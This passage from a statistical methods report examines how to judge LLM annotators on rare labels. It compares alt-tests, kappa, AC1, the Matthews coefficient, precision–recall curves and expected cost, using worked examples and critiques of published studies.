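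The ties in step 2 cause trouble when one label dominates. In one of the ten datasets, which contains ratings of machine-written summaries, the majority rating for consistency was 5 out of 5 on 89% of the items. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that an LLM that always answered 5 would pass. Only Mistral-7B, one of the weakest models in the study, had ratings similarly skewed towards 5, and it passed on consistency with an average advantage probability of 0.87. The other models, which gave a 5 only about 30% of the time, had about 0.45.

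The flaw is worse with a rare binary label. Suppose three people with the same error rates as before label items at 2% prevalence, and each is compared with an annotator that always answers "no". The two can differ only when the person says "yes", which happens on 3.8% of items. The person is ahead on the 1.5% of all items where the other two people also say "yes", the constant annotator is ahead on the 1.9% where both others say "no", and the rest are ties. The advantage probabilities are 0.981 for the person and 0.985 for the constant annotator, which would therefore pass easily with 100 items at any of the suggested margins. It comes out ahead because more than half of one person's "yes" labels are false positives, which the others rarely share.

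Calderon and colleagues offer a reweighted version for imbalanced labels. Each item is weighted by one divided by the frequency of its majority label, where the majority excludes the person set aside. Both labels then contribute equally to the advantage probabilities, much as the two classes do in balanced accuracy. If ties between the remaining two people are broken at random, the weighted probability falls to 0.81 for the constant annotator, against 0.99 for the person. This gap of 0.18 is larger than the margins for crowd-workers and skilled annotators but smaller than the 0.2 margin for experts. Given enough items, even the reweighted test could therefore accept a useless annotator when the comparison is with experts.

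Reweighting also exposes how little information the sample holds. The weighted t-test uses an effective sample size, which for two labels works out as

4 × majority-positive items × majority-negative items / all items

This is the same expression that earlier gave the effective sample size for balanced accuracy. With 2 positives among 100 items, it equals 7.8, far below the 30 that Calderon and colleagues require for the t-test. At 2% prevalence, a random sample would need about 1,280 items for an effective size of 100.

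### AltRA-Test

Few annotation projects have the same people label every item. A crowd-worker may label five and leave. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, adapt the idea to such data. Their test, by a group that includes all three inventors of the original one, needs at least three human labels for each item but doesn't need to know who gave them. It works by resampling:

1. Draw as many items as the sample contains, with replacement.
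2. For each drawn item, pick three of its human labels at random. These form the human panel.
3. Replace one of the three with the LLM's label. This is the mixed panel.
4. Compute the agreement within each panel over all items, normally with Krippendorff's alpha, and subtract the human figure from the mixed one.
5. Add a margin of 0.1 × (1 − human agreement), which allows disagreement to grow by a tenth.
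6. Repeat this a few hundred times. The LLM passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

Omar and colleagues ran the test on 201 model-dataset pairs, drawn from 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which asks the model to reason before answering, the model passed in 71 pairs. The number rose to 95 when passing with any one of up to five prompting techniques was enough. Part of that increase may be luck, since they did not set aside separate items for choosing the technique.

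The dataset mattered more than the prompt. Every model tested on star ratings of restaurant reviews passed, but none passed on a task about the intensity of loneliness, where people agreed with one another very closely. On one image dataset with independently known correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that matched or exceeded human accuracy passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that passing the test reflects real accuracy, but the images belonged to ten categories, a very different task from assigning a rare yes/no label. The choice of test also matters, since AltRA-Test and the original test agreed on 68 of the 94 pairs where both could be applied.

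### One hundred items and two positives

Omar and colleagues recommend at least 100 items and say this is often enough. In their main simulation, with four possible labels, an LLM that was truly better than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. In the real data, models that passed with 300 items typically needed about 111 to pass. At 2% prevalence, 100 random items contain two positives on average, and 13% of such samples contain none.

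In a sample with two positives that all three people recognize and six negatives that each have one wrong "yes", alpha is 0.48, so the margin is 0.05. If one person had missed one of the two positives, alpha would be 0.34, a drop of almost three times the margin. Alpha would drop by the same amount in a mixed panel if the LLM missed that item. The verdict on a good annotator would therefore depend mainly on those two positives.

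The paper's appendices don't examine rare labels separately, but they contain several warnings. Tasks with two labels were the hardest in the simulations. A better LLM passed only 82% of the time with 200 items, and less often with 100. Omar and colleagues explain that people often agree by chance when there are two labels, so a given error rate changes the chance-corrected agreement less. The same reasoning applies more strongly when one label is rare. The simulation drew the share of each label at random, and only about 4% of its two-label datasets would have had a rarer label at 2% or below (calculated here). Of the five real datasets with two labels, four are about which of two outputs people prefer, and the fifth is about irony. The proof that the test is reliable in large samples also assumes that the disagreement expected by chance stays above some fixed positive value, but this disagreement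 approaches zero as a label becomes rarer.

AltRA-Test handles the constant annotator better than the unweighted original because alpha corrects for chance agreement. In the 2% example, replacing one person with an annotator that always says "no" would lower alpha from 0.42 to 0.20 in a large sample, far more than the margin of 0.06 allows. The exception is a sample in which people barely agree beyond chance, as they would if it contained no real positives, because the margin is then at its widest. In simulations with human agreement near zero, an LLM that always gave the most frequent label passed in up to 32% of runs, and one that answered at random passed in 62% to 92%. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

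The guidance of 100 items shouldn't be applied to a label found in 2% of texts, because a random sample would need about 2,500 items, each with three human labels, to include 50 positives. A sample enriched with positives needs fewer items, but human agreement depends on prevalence. The same three people who reach an alpha of 0.42 at 2% would reach 0.78 on a sample that was half positive, so the verdict applies to the enriched sample and not to the original data.

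Neither test can reveal a mistake that the LLM shares with the human annotators, since both treat human agreement as the standard. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a team with one trusted expert instead measure the LLM and some non-experts against the expert's labels. For a rare label, this combines well with the methods of earlier sections. The expert checks an enriched set of positives and negatives, the LLM and a non-expert label the same items, and the team compares the LLM's sensitivity and specificity with the non-expert's.

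### Items with more than one defensible label

Some disagreement isn't error, because a post may be offensive on one reasonable reading of the codebook and harmless on another. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy. If people have to choose one label for such a post, the LLM annotator may choose the other without being wrong.

Ambiguous items have a larger effect on balanced accuracy when the positive label is rare. Suppose that 1,000 items include 20 clear positives, 960 clear negatives and 20 for which either label is defensible, and that people label half of the ambiguous items positive. Two annotators label every clear item correctly, but one answers "no" to all the ambiguous items and scores 0.83, while the other answers "yes" to all of them and scores 0.99. Every label they gave is defensible, yet their scores differ by 0.16 because ambiguous items make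 up a third of the reference positives but only 1% of the reference negatives.

One way around this is to let people mark both labels as acceptable, and to count an annotator's answer as wrong only if nobody could defend it. Both annotators would then score 1.0. The team can separately report how often each one flags the ambiguous items, because those flags still affect prevalence estimates. In this example, the flag rate is 2% for one annotator and 4% for the other.

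Disagreement can also depend on which groups annotators belong to. Calderon and colleagues note that often only one annotator, from an underrepresented group, flags offensive content. Because a majority vote would overrule that annotator, they suggest giving such items more weight. Omar and colleagues tested for group differences on 350 conversations that 123 people had rated for safety. Four models passed when the human labels came from the whole pool. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed narrowly among Latinx annotators, but an occasional failure in 13 tests is expected by chance.

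## Which other metrics to use, and for what

Papers on LLM annotators report many metrics besides balanced accuracy, and these can give very different impressions of the same four counts. The annotator from the running example scores anywhere from 0.20 to 0.94, depending on the metric. (Figures in this section for that annotator and for invented examples are calculated here.)

### One annotator, seven scores

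The table compares the annotator, which flags 12 of 20 positives and 49 of 980 negatives, with one that flags the same number of items at random and one that always answers "no". TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. "Agreement" is the share of items that the annotator and the reference label the same way.

| Metric | Formula | Running example | Random flags | Always "no" |
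|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.20 | 0.02 | undefined |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Matthews correlation | (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √(flagged × unflagged × positives × negatives) | 0.32 | 0 | undefined, usually set to 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) | 2 × agreement − 1 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
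| Gwet's AC1 | as kappa, with a different chance agreement | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.775 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

PABAK and AC1 both rank the annotator that finds nothing above the one that finds 12 positives. PABAK is plain accuracy on a different scale, so it has the same paradox. AC1 subtracts an allowance for chance, but a very small one. Kappa's chance agreement is the agreement to expect from random labels at the two observed rates:

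prevalence × flag rate + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − flag rate) = 0.921

AC1 instead calculates chance agreement as 2m(1 − m), where m is the mean of prevalence and flag rate. Here m is 0.0405, so chance agreement is 0.078. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, this term cannot exceed 0.5, and it approaches zero as a label becomes rarer.

F1 passes this check but can hide how many positives an annotator misses. An annotator that catches 4 of the 20 positives, with 3 false positives, has the same F1 as the running example, 24/81 = 8/27. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) therefore reports both F1 and the number of relevant papers each model wrongly excluded. In a literature review, people usually catch an irrelevant paper when they read the full text, but nobody looks again at an excluded one.

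Weighted versions of F1 distinguish the running example from the annotator that catches four positives. The survey *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning* (Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues, 2025) explains that F2 emphasizes recall and F0.5 emphasizes precision. The running example scores 0.43 on F2 and 0.23 on F0.5, while the other annotator scores 0.23 on F2 and 0.42 on F0.5.

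### The dispute over the Matthews correlation

The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the annotator's labels and the reference labels, both coded as zeros and ones. Chicco and colleagues argue that it should be the default metric because it is high only when sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value are all high. A high balanced accuracy guarantees that sensitivity, specificity and at least one of the other two are high, but precision can still be low when positives are rare.

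In the first use case from Chicco and colleagues, a classifier catches 100 of 101 positives and wrongly flags 5,000 of 99,900 negatives. Youden's J is 0.94, but precision is 0.02 and the Matthews coefficient is 0.136. A flagged item is 19 times as likely to be positive as an item picked at random, but that probability is below 2%. They accept that the classifier could still be useful for ruling out the items it doesn't flag.

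The two metrics are linked by an identity:

Matthews coefficient = J × √[prevalence × (1 − prevalence) / (flag rate × (1 − flag rate))]

In the running example, this is 0.55 × √(0.0196/0.0573) = 0.32. The coefficient is lower than J whenever the annotator flags far more items than there are positives. For a rare label, it is also close to the geometric mean of precision and sensitivity, because the other two rates are nearly 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, so the two metrics usually lead to similar conclusions for rare labels.

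Chicco and colleagues concede that a Matthews coefficient near zero is not evidence of guessing. They imagine students who look up some of the answers to a yes/no exam and guess the rest. As with Peirce's forecaster, J equals the share they looked up, while the Matthews coefficient also depends on how many answers are "yes" and how often the students write "yes". They also concede that a better classifier can have a lower coefficient if it is tested on a different data set. A classifier with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.7 has a coefficient of 0.4 on balanced data, while one with 0.8 for both has only 0.3 on data with 5% positives.

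The Matthews coefficient can also seem too high. In another of their use cases, it is 0.30 while J is 0.091. Swapping the labels changes neither metric, and the annotator then catches 1 of 11 positives and wrongly flags none of 90,000 negatives. Its one correct flag is enough to give it nearly the same coefficient as in the running example.

Chicco and colleagues' test on real data adds little. They trained four classifiers to tell colon cancer patients from healthy people, and the classifier with the highest Matthews coefficient was not the one with the highest balanced accuracy. But each test set held only a fifth of the 62 people in the data, and the four classifiers' Matthews coefficients ranged only from 0.41 to 0.45. The paper did not report the uncertainty in these scores, "for the sake of simplicity".

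Zhu (2020) disagrees, arguing in *On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* that the coefficient deteriorates seriously on imbalanced data and is unsuitable for it. The next table gives the metrics at three prevalences for an annotator with the running example's error rates.

| Prevalence | F1 | Matthews | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
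| 50% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.775 |
| 2% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.775 |
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.775 |

The Matthews coefficient falls steeply as the label gets rarer, but so does precision, from 0.92 to 0.01. For somebody who has to read the flagged items, the annotator is worse on the rarer label. Zhu's objection is strongest when the prevalence of the test set is arbitrary, as in an enriched sample. Chicco and colleagues themselves say it may be best to ignore the coefficient in that case.

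Lovell and colleagues object to the search for a single best metric. They think any single number loses information and the right choice depends on the application. They also note that the claim Zhu disputes, that the Matthews correlation coefficient is a balanced measure even when classes differ greatly in size, seems to come from Wikipedia editors and not from the researchers who promote the coefficient. They think the titles of the papers by Chicco and co-authors make a stronger claim than the papers do.

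Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, makes a more specific criticism of the Matthews coefficient. When two systems have the same J, the coefficient is higher for the one whose decisions are split less evenly between the classes. For example, with 500 positives and 500 negatives, a system that misses 450 positives and makes no other error has a J of 0.10 and a coefficient of 0.23. A system that gets 225 wrong in each class has the same J but a coefficient of 0.10. Ferrer calls this undesirable because how often a system gives a certain answer is neither good nor bad in itself.

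But the preference for the Matthews coefficient makes sense for comparing two models. How easily a difference can be detected depends on J/√(y(1 − y)), where y is the flag rate, and the Matthews coefficient is that factor multiplied by a constant that depends only on the data set. Flag rates vary most by chance when they are near 50%. In Ferrer's example, the second system would need about five times as many responses as the first to detect the same small difference between two models. Judges A and B in case 1 were almost equally good at detecting such differences, and their coefficients are 0.43 and 0.42.

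The Matthews coefficient has a similar role in estimating prevalence. If a team combines a random human-labelled sample with a very large number of annotator labels, the best version of PPI++ reduces the variance of the estimate by a share equal to the square of the coefficient. In the running example that share is 0.32² = 0.10, which is why the annotator improved precision only as much as adding about 115 human labels to the original 1,000. To match the effect of adding another 1,000, it would need a coefficient of 0.71.

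Both results require a coefficient calculated at the prevalence where the team will use the annotator. On a sample that is half positive, the annotator in the running example would score 0.59, and the team would expect far too much from it.

### High agreement and a kappa near zero

Kappa is the usual measure of agreement between two people, or between a person and a model. For rare labels, it often gives results that look absurd. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label each step in the work of AI research agents, for example as a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence. Three experts reviewed the labels in 25 of the 626 records and marked nearly all of them correct. The second and third experts agreed on 98.8% of 415 steps, yet their kappa was −0.006.

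This report's calculations from the published figures show that the two experts disagreed on five nodes. One expert rejected two labels, the other rejected three, and they had no rejection in common. Agreement expected by chance was 98.8%, the same as the observed agreement to one decimal place. If the experts had shared one of these rejections, kappa would have been 0.40.

Kappa accurately reflects one narrow fact, that these two experts showed no agreement about which labels were wrong, but it doesn't show that this result is based on five rejections. Methodologists call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, or prevalence paradox.

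Ríos-García and colleagues write that PABAK, which was 0.976 for this pair, "corrects for this imbalance" and confirms that disagreements are rare. PABAK is only a rescaling of the 98.8% raw agreement, which already showed that disagreements are rare. It replaces the chance agreement expected from these two experts with 0.5, the value for two people who each toss a coin, and adds no information about the rare label. An expert who marked everything correct without reading it would have had a PABAK of 0.99 with the expert who rejected two labels.

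The next comparison shows what the adjustment loses (rejections reconstructed here from the published figures).

| | Experts 2 and 3 | Experts 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 415 | 416 |
| Labels rejected by each | 2 and 3 | 26 and 3 |
| Labels rejected by both | 0 | 3 |
| Agreement | 98.8% | 94.5% |
| Kappa | −0.006 | 0.197 |
| PABAK | 0.976 | 0.889 |

The first expert also rejected all three labels that the third expert rejected, which is some evidence that they recognize the same mistakes. Kappa is higher for this pair, but PABAK is higher for the pair that never agreed on a mistake.

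The same arithmetic affects the paper's comparison of people with the model. Experts agreed with the model on 95.7% of labels and with one another on 92.6%, from which Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the model is at least comparable to a human expert. But agreement with the model appears to be the share of its labels that an expert accepted. This treats the model as an annotator that always answers "correct", so two experts who reject different labels will each agree with it more than with each other. The high acceptance rate is good evidence that experts saw few mistakes, but it can't be compared directly with the rate of agreement between experts.

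Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) interpret a similar result the opposite way in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*. Language models judged whether a medical chatbot's answers suggested lab tests or a specialist, which few did. Llama and OLMo agreed on 97.58% of answers but had a kappa of 0.000, and the researchers concluded that the two models did not agree on which answers should get the label. OLMo and Qwen agreed slightly less often, on 96.24%, but had a kappa of 0.375. A high rate of agreement on a rare label therefore doesn't force kappa to zero. PABAK would have hidden the difference between the pairs (0.95 for Llama and OLMo, 0.92 for OLMo and Qwen, calculated here).

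Some papers blame the paradox for results it can't explain. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared an LLM judge with people on violations by coding agents. Kappa was 0.85 for one type of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 for two others, which the paper attributes largely to the rarity of those violations. Rarity can push kappa towards zero but can't make it negative, because kappa always has the same sign as J. A negative value means that the judge flagged a smaller share of the violations than of the harmless cases. With few violations this may be due to chance, but the sample still provides no evidence that the judge can detect them.

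### Why AC1 is popular, and what to report with it

Several recent papers on LLM labels have moved from kappa to AC1. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) uses AC1 as its main measure because kappa drops towards zero in groups of documents where one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), which labels rare tactics such as apologies, describes AC1 as more faithful than a multi-rater version of kappa because annotators mostly agree even when positives are rare.

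Annotators mostly agree that the tactic is absent, which is easy when it is rare. For fixed error rates, AC1 rises from 0.56 to 0.95 as prevalence falls from 50% to 0.1%, while kappa falls, although AC1 is often described as stable under imbalance. Random flags can produce an AC1 of 0.9 on a rare label, as the first table shows.

Readers may also judge AC1 by the verbal scale they know from kappa. That scale calls anything above 0.80 "almost perfect", which would include the AC1 of the annotator that always answers "no". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and kappa values can't be compared and that the scale is inappropriate for AC1.

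Reporting several coefficients together is safer. *Whose Safety?* (2026) gives raw agreement, kappa and AC1 for each label, with bootstrap intervals. For rare labels, agreement on the positives alone is a more direct measure. This is F1, which Powers notes has long been known in statistics as the proportion of specific agreement. It equals twice the number of items that both annotators flag, divided by the total number of flags from the two. If a rejection counts as a flag, F1 is 0 for experts 2 and 3 and 6/29 = 0.21 for experts 1 and 3 (calculated here). Printing F1 next to the counts lets a reader see how far two annotators agree on the rare label and how few cases the score is based on.

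### When the annotator gives a rating

Some annotators return a rating or a probability instead of a yes or no. Each possible cut-off gives a sensitivity and a false positive rate, and the ROC curve plots the first against the second. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 at any prevalence. For an annotator that returns only yes or no, the curve has a single point between its two ends, and Powers shows that the AUC then equals balanced accuracy.

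The precision–recall curve plots precision against sensitivity (recall) instead. The area under it is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall, and guessing gives an area about equal to the prevalence. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that the two areas rank models in the same order if one model's curve lies above the other's everywhere. If the curves cross, the precision–recall area favours the model that does better at low false positive rates.

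Suppose that two annotators rate the same 1,000 items as high, medium or low.

| Rating | Annotator X: positives | Annotator X: negatives | Annotator Y: positives | Annotator Y: negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8 | 2 | 12 | 49 |
| Medium | 4 | 300 | 6 | 200 |
| Low | 8 | 678 | 2 | 731 |

Y has the larger ROC area (0.88 against 0.71), but X has the larger precision–recall area (0.34 against 0.14), which is computed by weighting the precision at each cut-off by the recall that cut-off adds. A team with time to read ten items should use X, because eight of the ten would be real cases. A team that needs to find nearly all of the 20 real cases should use Y, which gives only two of them a low rating.

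The area under the precision–recall curve is not always the better choice when classes are imbalanced, though many researchers assume it is. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows this and warns that the metric can unduly favour improvements in groups where positives are more common. Someone choosing an annotator for several topics could therefore pick a model for its gains on the topic with the most positives while it stays poor on the rest.

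The precision–recall curve is also imprecise in small, imbalanced samples, as *Resolving power* notes. If X had rated one of its eight top positives low instead of high, the area under its curve would have dropped from 0.34 to 0.29.

### Likelihood ratios and a target prevalence

A likelihood ratio measures how much a label should change the probability that an item is positive. For a flag, it is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.60/0.05 = 12 in the running example. Multiplying the odds before the label by this ratio gives the odds after it. At 2% prevalence, a flag raises the odds from 20:980 to 240:980, a probability of 19.7%, which is the annotator's precision. For an unflagged item, the ratio is 0.40/0.95 = 0.42, which lowers the probability from 2% to 0.85%.

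Like balanced accuracy, these ratios don't depend on prevalence, and readers can use them to work out precision at any other prevalence. But ranking annotators by the ratio for a flag nearly ignores missed cases. That ratio is 100 for the earlier cautious annotator, which finds 10% of positives, and 4 for the liberal one, which finds 80%. An annotator with no false positives has an infinite ratio, however few positives it catches.

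Precision isn't the only metric that a team can carry over to a new prevalence. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, point out that sensitivity, specificity and prevalence determine all four counts as shares of the sample:

TP = sensitivity × prevalence

FN = (1 − sensitivity) × prevalence

TN = specificity × (1 − prevalence)

FP = (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

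The team can then recalculate any count-based metric for any prevalence it chooses. Balanced accuracy is accuracy recalculated for a prevalence of 50%.

In their example, which uses synthetic data, a model predicts a property of chemical compounds. On 2,000 compounds, 60% of them positive, it has a sensitivity of 0.68, a specificity of 0.85 and a Matthews coefficient of 0.520. Half of the compounds are of a kind the model isn't suited to. When those are excluded, sensitivity rises to 0.71 and specificity to 0.89, but the Matthews coefficient falls to 0.377, because 90% of the remaining compounds are positive. If the coefficient is recalculated for 50% prevalence both before and after the exclusion, it rises from 0.538 to 0.610.

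Guesné and colleagues recommend 50% as the standard reference prevalence. That works for comparing results across data sets, but it hides how false positives can outnumber true positives when a label is rare. The prevalence in actual use is more informative for choosing an annotator. A team with an enriched sample can measure the two error rates on it and use them to report F1 or the Matthews coefficient at 2% prevalence. The result depends heavily on the estimated false positive rate. If that rate were 4% or 6% in the running example instead of 5%, precision would be 0.23 or 0.17.

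### Expected cost

All the metrics so far have a built-in view of how bad a missed positive is compared with a false positive. Ferrer recommends choosing the two costs openly and reporting the average cost per item:

expected cost = cost of a miss × prevalence × (1 − sensitivity) + cost of a false positive × (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Dividing this by the cost of always answering "no" or always answering "yes", whichever is lower, gives the normalized expected cost. A perfect annotator scores 0, and one that scores above 1 is worse than giving that same answer every time. The formula can use the prevalence the team expects in practice, even if the labelled sample has a different share of positives.

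In the running example, we can count each false positive as one unit of loss, such as a few minutes of a reviewer's time. The annotator misses 8 positives and wrongly flags 49 negatives. Always answering "no" would miss all 20 positives, and always answering "yes" would wrongly flag all 980 negatives.

| Cost of a miss | Annotator | Always "no" | Always "yes" | Normalized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
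| 3 | 73 | 60 | 980 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 129 | 200 | 980 | 0.65 |
| 49 | 441 | 980 | 980 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 1,649 | 4,000 | 980 | 1.68 |

The annotator is worth using if a miss is between about 4 and 116 times as bad as a false positive. Below that range, the harm from false positives outweighs the benefit of the cases it catches. Above it, it is better to treat every item as positive and have people read them all.

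Balanced accuracy corresponds to the third row. At 2% prevalence it weights a miss 49 times as heavily as a false positive, and the normalized cost is 1 − J, or 0.45. At 0.1% prevalence the ratio is 999 to 1. Few teams that report balanced accuracy have deliberately chosen such a ratio.

A cost ratio also settles comparisons that the other metrics leave open. The cautious annotator misses 90 of 100 positives and wrongly flags 10 of 9,900 negatives, while the liberal one misses 20 and wrongly flags 1,980. The liberal annotator has the lower total cost only if a miss costs more than about 28 times as much as a false positive. Teams often don't know the ratio precisely, but they may well know whether it is nearer 5 or 500. Ferrer's formula also allows more than two decisions, so if an annotator can answer "send this to a person", that answer can have its own cost.

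### Matching the metric to the purpose

None of these metrics makes up for a shortage of positives. In the running example, the 95% interval for sensitivity is 0.39 to 0.78. Across that interval, with the false positive rate fixed at 5%, F1 ranges from 0.20 to 0.37, the Matthews coefficient from 0.20 to 0.42, and kappa from 0.18 to 0.35. The normalized cost, with a miss weighted ten times as heavily as a false positive, ranges from 0.46 to 0.86. AC1 barely changes, from 0.93 to 0.94, but only because positives hardly affect it.

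| Purpose | Metrics to use | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Finding rare cases for people to review | Precision and sensitivity at the prevalence of use; expected cost if one number must decide; the precision–recall curve if the annotator gives ratings | Sensitivity needs labels from unflagged items |
| Estimating prevalence | The standard error of the estimate itself; the Matthews coefficient at the prevalence of use, for PPI++ | Small errors in specificity, if the team uses the Rogan–Gladen correction |
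| Comparing how often two models show a behaviour | J/√(y(1 − y)), or the Matthews coefficient, at the prevalence of use | Error rates that differ between the models, so measure J separately on each |
| Replacing a human annotator | Sensitivity and specificity of the model and of a person against the same trusted labels; specific agreement on positives, with counts | High PABAK or AC1 from an annotator that rarely or never flags anything |
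| Comparing results across data sets or segments | Balanced accuracy, with sensitivity and specificity | Segments with few positives, and false positives among the reference labels |

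## Deciding and reporting

A team that has picked suitable metrics still has to decide whether its annotator is good enough to use. For that it needs a required level for each rate that matters. It should write these levels down before it sees any scores, or it may settle for whatever the annotator happened to reach. (Examples in this section that don't name a study are invented or come from the running example, and their figures are calculated here.)

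### Requirements before scores

The requirements depend on how the labels will be used. Suppose the team in the running example wants to collect cases of a rare behaviour, and people will read everything the annotator flags. The team wants to find at least half of the cases, so it requires a sensitivity of at least 0.50. Its reviewers will read up to ten flagged items for each real case, so it requires a precision of at least 0.10. It also lists the segments it will report, so that it can't later drop the ones that have poor results.

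Requiring a minimum balanced accuracy instead would work poorly. An annotator with a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.95 has a balanced accuracy of 0.75, and so does one with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.80. At 2% prevalence, the first has a precision of 0.18 and the second 0.07, so only the first suits these reviewers.

### Three verdicts

The team then compares the 95% interval for each rate with the required level. The annotator meets the requirement if the whole interval is above the level and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the level, there is not enough data to decide.

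| Rate | Observed | 95% Wilson interval | Required | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 12 of 20 = 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.78 | 0.50 | not enough data |
| Precision | 12 of 61 = 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.31 | 0.10 | meets |

The annotator has to meet both requirements, so the overall verdict is "not enough data". Its balanced accuracy of 0.775 is far above what guessing could produce, but the team still doesn't know whether it finds half of the cases.

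With 20 positives and a required sensitivity of 0.50, an annotator passes if it catches at least 15, fails if it catches five or fewer, and otherwise gets "not enough data". An annotator with a true sensitivity of 0.80 would pass in 80% of samples. One with a true sensitivity of 0.60 would pass in only 13%, and nearly all the other samples would give "not enough data". With 200 positives, the annotator with a sensitivity of 0.60 would pass about 83% of the time.

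A segment with three or fewer positives always gets the verdict "not enough data". Confirming that an annotator meets a required sensitivity of 0.80 takes at least 16 positives, and 0.90 takes at least 35, even if the annotator catches every one. In the running example, all four topics get "not enough data", including relationships, where the annotator caught 8 of 11 positives.

If the result is "not enough data", the team should not proceed as if the annotator had passed. It can label more positives, or use the annotator only where people check its labels. If it labels more, it should decide beforehand how many, because a team that adds a few at a time and stops as soon as the interval is entirely above the required level will accept too many poor annotators.

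### Required levels in literature screening

*LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) recommends a similar rule for language models that pick out relevant papers for a literature review. The reviewers decide in advance what share of relevant papers the model may miss, then check the model on a random sample. If it misses more than that and there is no obvious way to improve the prompt, people do the screening. The paper's example of an acceptable result is a lower confidence limit above 0.8, evidently for recall.

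This test is hard to pass with a small sample. In one review that the paper reanalyses, 172 of about 4,500 papers were relevant, so a random sample of 500 would contain about 19. The model would have to find all 19 to get a lower limit above 0.8, and a model with a true recall of 0.95 would do that only 38% of the time (calculated here). A rule with only two outcomes would usually reject this model just because the sample is too small.

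Required levels can also settle which model to use. Madeyski and colleagues give the counts for several models on a review with 9,695 papers, 515 of them relevant. (Precision and balanced accuracy are calculated here.)

| Model | Relevant papers found | Irrelevant papers flagged | Recall | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 189 | 213 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
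| GPT-4.1 mini | 289 | 331 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 485 | 1,743 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 505 | 7,598 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet has the highest accuracy but misses 63% of the relevant papers, and GPT-4.1 mini has the highest Matthews coefficient but misses 44%. If the reviewers had required a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.10, only GPT-4o would have passed. GPT-4o also ranks first here on balanced accuracy and on the paper's own metric, a Matthews coefficient that counts each relevant paper ten times, though somebody has to choose that weight.

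### Finding out why an annotator fails

When an annotator fails, the cause may be the model, the codebook or the reference labels. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes an audit for distinguishing these causes. A researcher first calculates precision, recall and F1 for each class and looks for classes that the model confuses, then reads five to ten documents for each kind of error to see where it comes from.

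One of the two audited codebooks sorts news reports about political violence in Pakistan into 12 types. On a sample with up to 50 documents per class, Llama 3.3 70B had a weighted F1 of 0.71, but its F1 for the class "Other" was only 0.40. This low score has little effect on weighted F1 because "Other" makes up only 6.5% of the corpus. If F1 for "Other" dropped to zero, the average weighted by corpus shares would fall by only 0.026 (calculated here).

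The codebook defined "Other" mainly by what it excluded. It also let coders label any discovery of a body with bullet wounds an assassination, even if nothing suggested that the killer had singled out the victim. Tai and Li rewrote both entries and tested them on new documents. F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.03 to 0.19. Weighted F1 rose only from 0.722 to 0.727, with an interval for the gain that included zero, so a researcher who looked only at weighted F1 would have missed the improvement. Tai and Li did not revise the entry for government attacks on civilians, another weak class, because near-identical reports of such attacks had different reference labels.

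Tai and Li drew 20 documents per class from their sample 200 times to see whether a smaller sample would have led to the same diagnosis. "Other" was the weakest class in 96% of the draws, and its confusion with assassinations reappeared in 97%. They call these results specific to their applications. The draws also overlap heavily, since two sets of 20 from the same 50 documents share eight on average. Finding the weakest class is easier than measuring how weak it is. If the model recognized 8 of 20 "Other" documents, the interval for its recall would run from 0.22 to 0.61 (the average overlap and this interval are calculated here).

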